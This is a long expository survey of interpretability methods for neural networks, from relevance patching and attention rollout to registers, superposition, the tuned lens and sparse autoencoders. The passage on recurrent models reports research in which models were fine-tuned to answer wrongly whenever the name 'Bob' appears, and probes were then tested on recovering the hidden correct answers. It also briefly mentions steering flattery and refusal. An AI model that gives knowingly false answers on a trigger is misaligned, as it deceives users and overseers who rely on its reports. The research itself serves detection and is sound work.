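Relevance scores can also be used to estimate the results of an experiment, in which case agreement with the experiment matters more than the scores' total. The experiment, activation patching, replaces one internal activation with its value from another run and measures the effect on the output. Because this requires a separate run for every component, researchers often estimate the effect with attribution patching, which multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps this formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation. Both estimates need only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all components.

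The normalisation example shows why fixing the divisor might help. If a changes from 3 to −3 while b stays at 4, the output of a / √(a² + b²) falls from 0.6 to −0.6, a change of −1.2. The gradient predicts −6 × 0.128 = −0.768. With the divisor fixed at 5, the prediction is −6/5 = −1.2, which is exact because the vector's length does not change. The fixed divisor does worse if the whole vector doubles to (6, 8). The output stays at 0.6, as the gradient predicts, but the fixed divisor predicts a rise of 0.6.

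Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, B and A went to the [place]. B gave a [object] to A", where A and B are names and the model has to supply the final name. The second prompt in each pair swaps the names. The table gives the correlation with activation patching for four of their eight models, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
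|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and component. It used no special rule for attention, so the improvement comes from constant divisors and the rules for activation functions and products. This fits Ali and colleagues' finding that normalisation was the larger problem. The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models, are much weaker, and a correlation of 0.55 is too low to justify skipping the real experiment on the components that matter. The prompts are also a favourable case, because swapping two names probably changes the lengths of most internal vectors very little. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list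 free-form text and tasks without a ready-made second prompt as open problems.

### How wrong is the sum?

Defenders of additive scores can accept all of this and still use them, because the theorem concerns exact equality on every possible sequence, whereas an explanation usually concerns one text and small changes to it. A sum can approximate a transformer well near one input. The ranking tests support this defence, since SHAP did about as well as a surrogate built specifically for transformers.

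But the defence works only if someone checks how large the error is, so the scores must make predictions that can be tested by running the model. Suppose a model rates "good good" as 2, "good" as 2 and an empty text as 0. The Shapley value of each word is 1. Adding the scores predicts that deleting one word lowers the output to 1, but it stays at 2, so the error is 1. Leemann and colleagues' removal test makes the same comparison on real reviews, and a user can repeat it on a single text with a few dozen runs. The equivalent test for RelP is to patch a sample of components and compare the measured effects with the estimates.

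Such a check covers only the kind of change it tries. An explanation that predicts the effect of deleting ten random words may still fail to predict the effect of inserting "not". Tests of this kind also cannot resolve some differences between scores. The two ways of multiplying x₁x₂x₃ give the same output for every input, so no experiment on the inputs can show whether x₃ should score 12 or 6.

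## Reading internal positions as places in the input

Relevance propagation carries a score back to the input pixels or words. Many heat maps are instead made by scoring the positions in an internal layer and treating each one as a place in the input. This works only under the locality condition, which requires the vector at each position to describe the matching part of the input.

### Why the map fits a convolutional network

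A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. With 3 × 3 filters, a unit in the first layer depends only on a 3 × 3 square of pixels, a unit in the second layer on a 5 × 5 square, and a unit in the third on a 7 × 7 square. Each square is centred on the place in the image that corresponds to the unit's position in its layer.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, built their heat maps on this property. A late layer consists of feature maps, which are grids of numbers Aᵏ, one for each learned feature. For a class with score y, each feature map gets a weight equal to its average gradient over the Z cells of the grid, and the heat map is the weighted sum:

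α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂Aᵏ_ij

L_ij = ReLU(Σ_k α_k Aᵏ_ij)

Both formulas work for any grid of numbers. The match between grid cells and parts of the image matters only when the software stretches the grid to the size of the image and overlays it. In the image classifier VGG-16, the last grid is 14 × 14, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Colouring those pixels implies that the cell's numbers describe them, and Grad-CAM does not check this.

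Even VGG-16 only loosely guarantees that a unit's position matches a place in the image. Because the network also shrinks the image between layers, a unit in the last convolutional layer depends on a square 196 pixels wide, which is most of the picture. Pixels near the centre of the square affect the unit by many more routes than pixels at its edge, so the match rests partly on a strong tendency for central pixels to matter more. Selvaraju and colleagues tested the match by using the maps to draw boxes around objects. The top prediction had the wrong class or a badly placed box in 56.51% of images, compared with 61.12% for boxes from plain gradients. The 56.51% includes the 30.38% of images where the class was wrong.

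### What attention changes

Attention has no such square, because a head can put any weight on any position it is allowed to attend to. A single layer can therefore bring in information from any of those positions. The residual stream favours the position's own token, since each layer adds to what is already there, but it doesn't limit how much information comes from other positions.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much of each input token remains at its position in BERT, using 408 texts averaging 58 tokens. They trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input embeddings and looked up the nearest token in the same text. This recovered 93% of the tokens. They also computed each input token's share of a vector's total sensitivity to the input. The position's own token had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer,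 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. At 30% of the positions in the last two layers, another token had a larger share.

The 93% is weaker evidence for locality than it looks. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes an algorithm, SipIt, that reconstructs the whole input from the vector at the last position. If SipIt can recover every token from one vector, then being able to recover a vector's own token doesn't show that the vector mainly represents that token. The shares are more informative, and 10.7% is still about six times an equal share among 58 tokens.

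Language models complicate this reading because they have to predict the next token. In a 12-layer transformer studied in *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026), the loss of a linear probe for the previous token rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, as the vectors switched to predicting the next token. A colour that comes from the last layers may therefore reflect the following word more than the one underneath it.

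### Attention rollout

Since deep attention weights connect mixtures of words, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed tracing them back to the input. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads of each layer into one matrix of weights W and combines it with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first gives each input token's share in each final position. Suppose a two-layer model takes two tokens as input. In layer 1, the combined weights are 0.7 and 0.3 for position 1, and 0.4 and 0.6 for position 2. In layer 2, position 1 has a raw attention weight of 0.8 on position 2, so its combined weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The second token's share in position 1 is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.42, about half the raw attention weight.

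Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural after phrases such as "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the prediction. Raw attention in the last layer had a correlation of 0.29 with this effect, and rollout had 0.71. On a DistilBERT model that classifies film reviews, they compared both methods with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

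Instead of locality, rollout assumes that tokens mix in proportion to the attention weights and that the residual connection always supplies half of the mix. It ignores the feed-forward blocks and the lengths of the vectors. The attention weights also may not be unique. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has clearly more tokens than a head's vectors have entries (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of weights generally produce the same output. For example, if three positions carry the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and the weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 both give an average of 2.

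Methods in this family also worked poorly when moved from text to images. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found in *SkipPLUS* that most were not competitive on vision transformers, partly because multiplying small numbers layer after layer can produce values close to zero. One method produced nearly blank maps on a standard model and did worse than random scores. Their remedy starts a new attribution at every layer from the middle of the network onwards and adds up the maps. It gave the best results on most tests, but it also assumes locality, because it treats positions in the middle layers as patches of the image. Its success suggests that the positions in those networks still match their patches fairly well.

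### Blank patches that describe the whole image

A vision transformer usually has one extra input, the class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. Researchers often draw this token's attention to the image patches as a heat map. These maps outline objects neatly in DINO, a model trained without labels, but contain bright spots on empty background in its successor, DINOv2.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) traced the spots to patches with unusually long vectors. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors were shorter than 100, but 2.37% were longer than 150. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, in patches that closely resembled their neighbours. To find out what the outliers contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single outlier vectors and single normal ones.

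| Test on a single patch vector | Ordinary patches | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image predicted correctly | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Average distance from the true position | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Error when reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class of the image predicted correctly | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Aircraft type predicted correctly | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Car model predicted correctly | 10.8% | 85.2% |

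The outliers had lost much of their local content but were far more useful for identifying the aircraft or car in the picture. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses patches that carry little information to store information about the whole image. Someone who finds a bright spot on blank sky could easily conclude that the classifier relies on the sky.

They added registers, extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any patch, to give the network somewhere else to store this information. The model discards the registers at the end. Training with four registers removed the outliers from the patches of all three kinds of model they tried. They then ran LOST, an algorithm that uses patch vectors to find objects without labels. With registers, its score on one dataset rose from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 for DeiT-III, but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 for OpenCLIP.

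Later work avoids retraining the whole network. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that fewer than ten neurons in an OpenCLIP model drive the outliers. They append an empty token, copy each neuron's highest activation to it and set that neuron to zero everywhere else. The same method can move the outliers to any patches, and Jiang and colleagues arranged them in the shape of a heart. This is strong evidence that an outlier's position need not reflect what the picture shows there. Setting the neurons to zero without moving their activations lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs those activations. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, instead add registers to a copy of the network and train a small part of its weights to match cleaned-up outputs of the original.

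*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on more models. It confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 and also found outliers in several models with fewer than 300 million parameters. In DINOv2-L, however, some bright spots in the attention map fell on vectors of ordinary length, so a search for long vectors would miss them. The pattern also changed in networks that merge patches between layers. In Swin-S, the longest vectors were slightly better than the others for reconstructing the pixels of their own patches.

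### A clean map can still mislead

Registers make the maps look better, but the class token can also use information from the registers. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested whether the patches still determine the result. In four sizes of DINOv2 with registers, they restricted the class token in the last layer to attend only to the patches or only to the registers.

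In the two smaller models, the patches alone gave almost the same representation of the images as the full model. In the largest, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the registers alone came closer to the full model than the patches did. For one image with a clean attention map, the similarity between what the patches contributed and the full output of the attention layer was −0.0092, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The map showed which patches the class token attended to, but what those patches contributed barely affected the output.

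Removing the registers doesn't solve this. In the largest DINOv2 without them, the class token's residual connection carries a nearly finished result into the last layer, and the patches add only small corrections. The spots in the old maps at least gave viewers a reason to doubt them, which is missing from maps without spots.

### Attention that collects on the first token

Language models have a version of the bright spot, called an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B goes to the marker that opens the text. The marker is the same for every prompt, so it can't be the reason for a particular answer.

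Sinks arise partly because softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when the head has nothing to add. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the vector a head takes from the first token is much shorter than those from other tokens. If it is a tenth as long, a weight of 0.8 on the first token contributes less (0.08) than a weight of 0.2 on another token (0.2). Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker, leaving the residual stream almost unchanged.

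An attention map ranks these two contributions in the wrong order, and rollout makes the error worse. If every position gives 80% of its attention to the first token, rollout moves 40% of the remaining credit there in each layer. After 12 layers, the first token has 99.8% of the credit. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour early tokens in models in which tokens cannot attend to later ones, and they advised correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to. Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it applies to corrects for sinks more directly.

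Different models may need different remedies. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that no single mechanism produces all sinks and cites reports of architectures with little or no sink.

### Sentiment stored at a comma

An attention sink can look important while contributing little. But punctuation can also matter a great deal inside the network, because of information the model has stored there. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. The model had to predict whether one of them felt excited or nervous about an invitation.

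One experiment replaced internal vectors with those from a story with the opposite preferences, while holding the attention weights fixed. Replacing the vectors for whole phrases, including the comma (such as "John hates parties,"), reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 75%. Replacing only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the commas by 37%. Like the commas, names repeated later in the story collected summaries of earlier text.

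Storage at the full stops mattered more when more text separated the preferences from the question. When the question followed soon after the preferences, replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each preference, the ratio was 1.15. Tigges and colleagues found the same behaviour in real film reviews that contained commas and were correctly classified by the model. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it from the commas alone lowered accuracy to 82%.

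A heat map over the middle layers of such a model would assign the comma about as much importance as the words before it. This is accurate for the internal position but misleading about the text, because the comma's vector holds a summary of "John hates parties". The map can also understate a word whose information has already moved to other positions. In a late layer, for example, "hates" may look irrelevant even though the answer depends on it. Changing the words of the input and rerunning the whole model avoids this error but introduces the problems with baselines and independence.

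Models differ widely in how much they store at punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to answer logic questions and set selected vectors to zero. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the vectors at the full stops and question mark were both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy. The same was true in one of a DeepSeek model's 24 layers and in none of Gemma's. The question mark's position may explain part of the GPT-2 result, since it ends the prompt and a language model normally produces its answer from the last position. But when the researchers swapped only the first full stop's vector between prompts, GPT-2 and DeepSeek often answered using the other prompt's fact, most often at layer 4, while the swap had little effect on Gemma.

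### How much locality survives

Many positions do remain tied to their place in the input. In BERT's last layers, a position's own token is still the largest single contributor 70% of the time, and Brunner and colleagues found that most of the context comes from close neighbours. In the largest DINOv2, 97.6% of the patches are not outliers, and a linear probe predicts the positions of these patches to within one patch on average.

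Attention sinks make attention maps harder to interpret, but they also help preserve locality by keeping the vectors at different positions distinct. Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect on the other positions. The effect spread much further when they removed the opening marker, because less attention then went to the sink and the heads mixed the remaining tokens more.

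Locality is thus a matter of degree, and researchers have to measure it for each model, even within one family. Lappe and Giese showed that the patches in the last layer of the base-sized DINOv2 largely determine the output, so a patch map from that layer is defensible, but the same map from the largest DINOv2 is not.

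## Dividing a network's state into variables

Even if a position in the network still matches its word, the vector at that position holds hundreds or thousands of numbers. To interpret the vector, a researcher has to decide which numbers, or combinations of numbers, to treat as units. Programmers who reverse engineer compiled software face a similar problem with a computer's memory. Olah (2022) bases an argument about neural networks on this comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*.

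| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary file | Weights |
| Processor | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or direction |

Olah argues that nobody can understand a network by going through its behaviour on every possible input, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Programmers avoid the same problem by reading the code, which is a finite description of what a program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description, but a weight is only meaningful to someone who knows what the activations at both of its ends represent, just as y = x + 5 is only meaningful to someone who knows what x and y stand for. These activations form a high-dimensional vector, so the original problem returns unless the vector splits into parts that people can understand separately, as a program's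 memory splits into variables. Olah concludes that finding such parts is arguably the central task of mechanistic interpretability.

The early steps of the argument are fairly sound. Olah, who once favoured considering only realistic inputs, argues that even realistic images vary in a great many ways, since almost any object could enter a photograph from any side. The claim that activations need a meaning of their own applies to most models, but not to transformers without feed-forward blocks, where researchers can describe every operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs.

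The last step is weak because it establishes only that mechanistic interpretability needs a state that splits into separate parts. The claim that networks have such a state is still a structural assumption, because a researcher can divide a vector in the wrong places and still get numbers for every part.

### Bytes, neurons and the residual stream

A computer's hardware gives a clue to how its state divides into variables. Processor instructions act on whole bytes, so programs tend to keep one thing in each byte. Olah argues that activation functions such as ReLU similarly encourage networks to keep one thing in each neuron, because they act on each neuron's value separately. A layer whose coordinates are special in this way has a privileged basis.

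Without an activation function, the coordinates of a layer's state are arbitrary. Suppose the state is (5, 0) and the next layer computes 2h₁ + h₂ = 10. If the coordinates are rotated so that the state becomes (3, 4), changing the two weights to 0.4 and 2.2 keeps the result the same, since 0.4 × 3 + 2.2 × 4 = 10. The two versions agree on every other state as well, but a feature that occupied one coordinate now occupies both. A ReLU rules out this substitution because its effect depends on the choice of coordinates. It leaves the state (0, 5) unchanged, but it turns the rotated version, (−4, 3), into (0, 3), which is (2.4, 1.8) in the original coordinates.

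In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units in Llama 3.1 8B that could reproduce its choice between verbs such as "is" and "are" while all other units stayed at their average values. The sets of neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, which have an activation function, were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates of the blocks' outputs, which a matrix has already mixed. About 200 neurons chosen by relevance propagation gave almost the full effect, roughly as few units as with features from sparse autoencoders. Neurons in a small set may still have more than one meaning each. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons that respond to several distinct concepts as widespread in large language models.

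Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that the coordinates of the residual stream aren't arbitrary. The architecture suggests they should be, because the stream has no activation function and every block reads from it and writes to it through a matrix. In a model with 1,280 coordinates, 20 to 60 of them reached extreme values in a typical layer. If features lay in random directions, the numbers in a vector would follow a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are) of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated the same vectors at random. They ruled out normalisation and rounding errors as the main causes and suspected Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately.

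Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same small model once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent. The excess kurtosis was more than 100 with Adam and about 0 with stochastic gradient descent. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that swapping coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam, but that a general rotation changed the fitted matrix by about a third of its size in one test.

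Special coordinates that arise from the training algorithm may not mean anything. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* by matching each residual-stream coordinate of one language model with the most similar coordinate of another and measuring the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The original coordinates did better than the random rotation in all 12 pairs of models, but the best rotation the researchers could find did far better than either. A single residual-stream coordinate is therefore a poor candidate for a variable, since it is just slightly more informative than a random direction. According to de Varda and colleagues, the original coordinates in vision networks come much closer to the best rotation, so inspecting single units is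 safer there.

### Three features in two dimensions

Choosing better directions can't always separate the features, because a network may store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this superposition. They trained small networks to compress a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

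With three features and two dimensions, W can assign the features directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The offset b can be zero.

| Active features | State h | Before ReLU | Recovered x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

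The network recovers any single feature perfectly because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. Two features active together come out at half strength, and three cancel completely. This is a good trade-off if the features are rare. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 0.03%. In the experiments, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions only when the features were rare. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

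Here the first coordinate responds to all three features, and no rotation can give each feature its own axis. A neuron can also respond to several features without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the features may lie at an angle to the axes, in which case a rotation would separate them.

Superposition also weakens the comparison with memory. A programmer can overwrite one variable without changing the others. In the example, setting the first coordinate to zero removes feature 1, but it also lowers the recovered value of feature 2 from 1 to 0.75. Even someone who knows all three directions exactly can't change one feature without affecting the others. Sparse autoencoders search for such directions, but they don't remove the overlap from the network.

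### A neuron whose meaning depends on the dataset

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) did this with neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In a set of questions from Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

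Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences, so the pattern from any one dataset would have looked convincing on its own. Across four datasets, however, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

"Neuron" here means one coordinate of the final vector at the marker that opens the text, so there was little reason to expect it to have a meaning of its own. Random directions produced patterns just as often (82%), so any direction can create the illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it mainly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together, with each dataset in its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close to each other and have something in common, but what they share can differ between datasets.

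Some directions did keep a meaning across datasets. The researchers checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset and for 1.9% across all four, which is a small share but far above chance.

### May an explanation depend on the data?

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. A stricter view is that an explanation of a network's mechanism shouldn't depend on a dataset at all, since the weights are the same for every input.

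There are good reasons to use data anyway. Programmers who reverse-engineer software also run it and watch what it does. An explanation that covers every conceivable state has to include cases that may never arise, such as all three features being active at once. Data can also help separate what a network has learned from accidental by-products. In the three-feature example, WᵀW contains a weight of −0.5 between every pair of features, even though the features are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such weights a central obstacle to understanding a model as a whole. To avoid these weights, they mostly studied graphs that explain one example at a time.

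An explanation fitted to narrow data can fail on unusual inputs, which are often the ones that matter for safety. For example, if someone tests the three-feature network only on inputs where features 2 and 3 are inactive, its first coordinate looks like a perfect detector of feature 1, but it isn't one in general.

A reasonable rule is that the data must cover the inputs the conclusion is about. Quora questions can support a claim about how BERT handles Quora questions, but not a claim about what neuron 221 means in general.

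### The same direction in every layer

A program can read a variable long after writing it because the variable's address stays the same. The logit lens depends on a similar assumption about directions. A transformer's output comes from the vector h at some layer plus everything that later layers add to it:

logits = unembed(normalise(h + later updates))

The logit lens leaves out the later updates:

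lens = unembed(normalise(h))

*interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the method with GPT-2. The predictions from GPT-2's middle layers were often sensible, even if wrong. For example, in a text about GPT-3, an early guess for the word after "model with 175" was "million", but the actual word was "billion".

The logit lens requires all layers to use the same directions, but it doesn't require a privileged basis. If someone rotates the whole residual stream, the unembedding rotates with it and the result is the same. But nostalgebraist notes that a model could rotate its state at every layer and still compute the same output, and the lens would then produce nonsense. Each layer of a transformer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it, which makes such rotations somewhat less likely but doesn't rule them out.

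*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) showed that the logit lens often fails. In one example with GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next token. The lens also systematically favoured some words. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from those of the final layer by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the average predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

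One cause is a baseline problem like the one with absent words. Leaving out the later updates amounts to setting them to zero, but they may add much the same vector on every input, and the unembedding relies on its presence. The other cause is that the directions themselves drift from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix A and offset b for each layer:

tuned lens = unembed(normalise(Ah + b))

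Belrose and colleagues trained A and b to match the model's own final predictions rather than the correct next words, so the lens is less likely to learn information that the model doesn't have. It was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. A lens trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers too, which suggests that directions change gradually from layer to layer.

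The learned translation makes the result harder to interpret. If a middle layer represents only "France" and the model's final answer is "Paris", the translation could learn to turn "France" into "Paris", and the lens would show "Paris" before the model had computed it. Belrose and colleagues partly address this by removing the directions that most affect the lens's output. Removing them also tended to have a large effect on the model's output. This is evidence that the lens uses the same information as the model, but it doesn't show that the layer already contains the answer.

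### From transformers to recurrent models

Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models. They pass a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens from one token to the next instead of attending to those tokens directly. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied three interpretability methods developed for transformers to these models with few changes, and most of the results carried over.

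The tuned lens again predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth. The exception was Mamba's early layers, where it mostly returned the input tokens. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba using the same table for embedding and unembedding. Sharing a table can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 does so too, and nostalgebraist found that its early layers almost never resembled the input.

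To steer the models, the researchers averaged the internal vectors for answers that showed a behaviour, subtracted the average for answers that didn't, and added the difference to the residual stream. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. Steering had little effect on flattery or refusal in either model. They could also steer through the recurrent summary, but steering through both at once had less effect than the two separate effects added together.

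In the last test, the researchers fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested whether the probes could find the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best type of probe averaged 0.78 for Mamba and 0.75 for BTLM. It was no better than chance on two of the eleven tasks, both arithmetic. On one of them, Mamba's own answers to hard "Alice" questions scored only 0.59, so there may have been little knowledge to find, but on the other they scored 0.77. A detector designed to distinguish hard "Bob" questions from hard "Alice" ones worked slightly less well on Mamba than on BTLM.

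All three methods work on the residual stream, and none uses attention weights. Mamba, RWKV and most recent transformers have such a stream, with normalisation before each update. The original 2017 transformer instead normalised after adding each update, and Paulo and colleagues consider it unclear whether the idea of a gradually refined prediction applies there. They didn't test methods that trace circuits, which also have to explain how information moves between tokens. Recurrent models differ most from transformers in how they move this information. Attention rollout, for example, can't be applied to Mamba, which has no attention weights to multiply.

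## What sparse autoencoders assume about concepts

To handle superposition, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns more directions than the activation vector has dimensions and uses only a few of them at a time. The approach comes from vision research, which applied it to photographs.

### From photographs to activations

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treated a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basis functions φ_i, which are fixed patterns of light and dark. They conjectured that a natural image needs only a few patterns out of a large set. Their algorithm, called sparse coding, looks for patterns and coefficients a_i that minimise

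Σ (patch − Σ_i a_i φ_i)² + λ Σ_i S(a_i / σ)

The first term adds up the reconstruction error over the pixels. The second is a penalty for using many coefficients. λ sets the penalty's weight, and σ is a scaling constant. S can be the absolute value, for example. With σ = 1, the coefficients (1, 0) then have a penalty of 1, while (0.71, 0.71), a vector of the same length, has a penalty of about 1.4.

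The two researchers trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten outdoor scenes. Most of the learned patterns were small and had a definite orientation and scale, much like the patterns that activate simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals. As a second, independent check on the assumption of sparsity, the researchers ran the algorithm on artificial images built from a few known patterns, and it recovered those patterns correctly.

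An SAE has almost the same objective, with an activation vector x in place of the patch. In the notation of Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, it computes

z = g(Wᵀx + b_e)

x̂ = Dz + b_d

The encoder, in the first line, gives each learned direction a score, and g sets most of the scores to zero. The entries of z are called latents. The decoder adds up the columns of D, weighted by the latents, to get the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z), where R is usually the sum of the latents or the number of nonzero latents.

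SAEs for language models keep the weighted sum and the preference for few active terms unchanged from the work on photographs, but they find the coefficients differently. Olshausen and Field's algorithm adjusted the coefficients for each patch until they settled, whereas an SAE computes them in a single step. The single step takes much less computation, but it restricts the codes that the SAE can produce. Researchers also lost the independent check, because they have no known list of a language model's concepts to compare the latents with.

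### What a single latent can isolate

Hindupur and colleagues worked out what the single-step encoder requires of the data. They describe g as a projection, which replaces the scores with the nearest point in a permitted set. The three common types of SAE differ in that set. (JumpReLU combines two projections, ReLU and a rounding to 0 or 1.)

| Encoder | Scores it keeps | Result for the scores (3, 1, −2, 0.5) |
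|---|---|---|
| ReLU | All positive scores | (3, 1, 0, 0.5) |
| JumpReLU | Scores above a learned threshold, here 0.8 | (3, 1, 0, 0) |
| TopK | The k largest positive scores, here k = 1 | (3, 0, 0, 0) |

A ReLU latent is active wherever its score w·x + b is positive, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU latent is also active on one side of a flat boundary. Either kind of latent can stand for one concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. Suppose a model represents cold, mild and hot as 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A ReLU latent can be active for hot alone or for cold alone, but any latent that is active for mild is also active for cold or hot.

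In a TopK SAE the latents compete, so their regions can have more complicated shapes. According to Hindupur and colleagues, a TopK SAE needs concepts that differ in angle. It also uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits the data only if all concepts have the same number of dimensions. With k = 8, a concept that varies in 30 independent ways gets eight latents, the same number as a concept that varies in only one.

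They tested both requirements on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They scored latents by F1, which equals 1 when a latent is active on all of a cluster's points and no others. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never more than 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK latents scored rather poorly on both. The second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, while the other types used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

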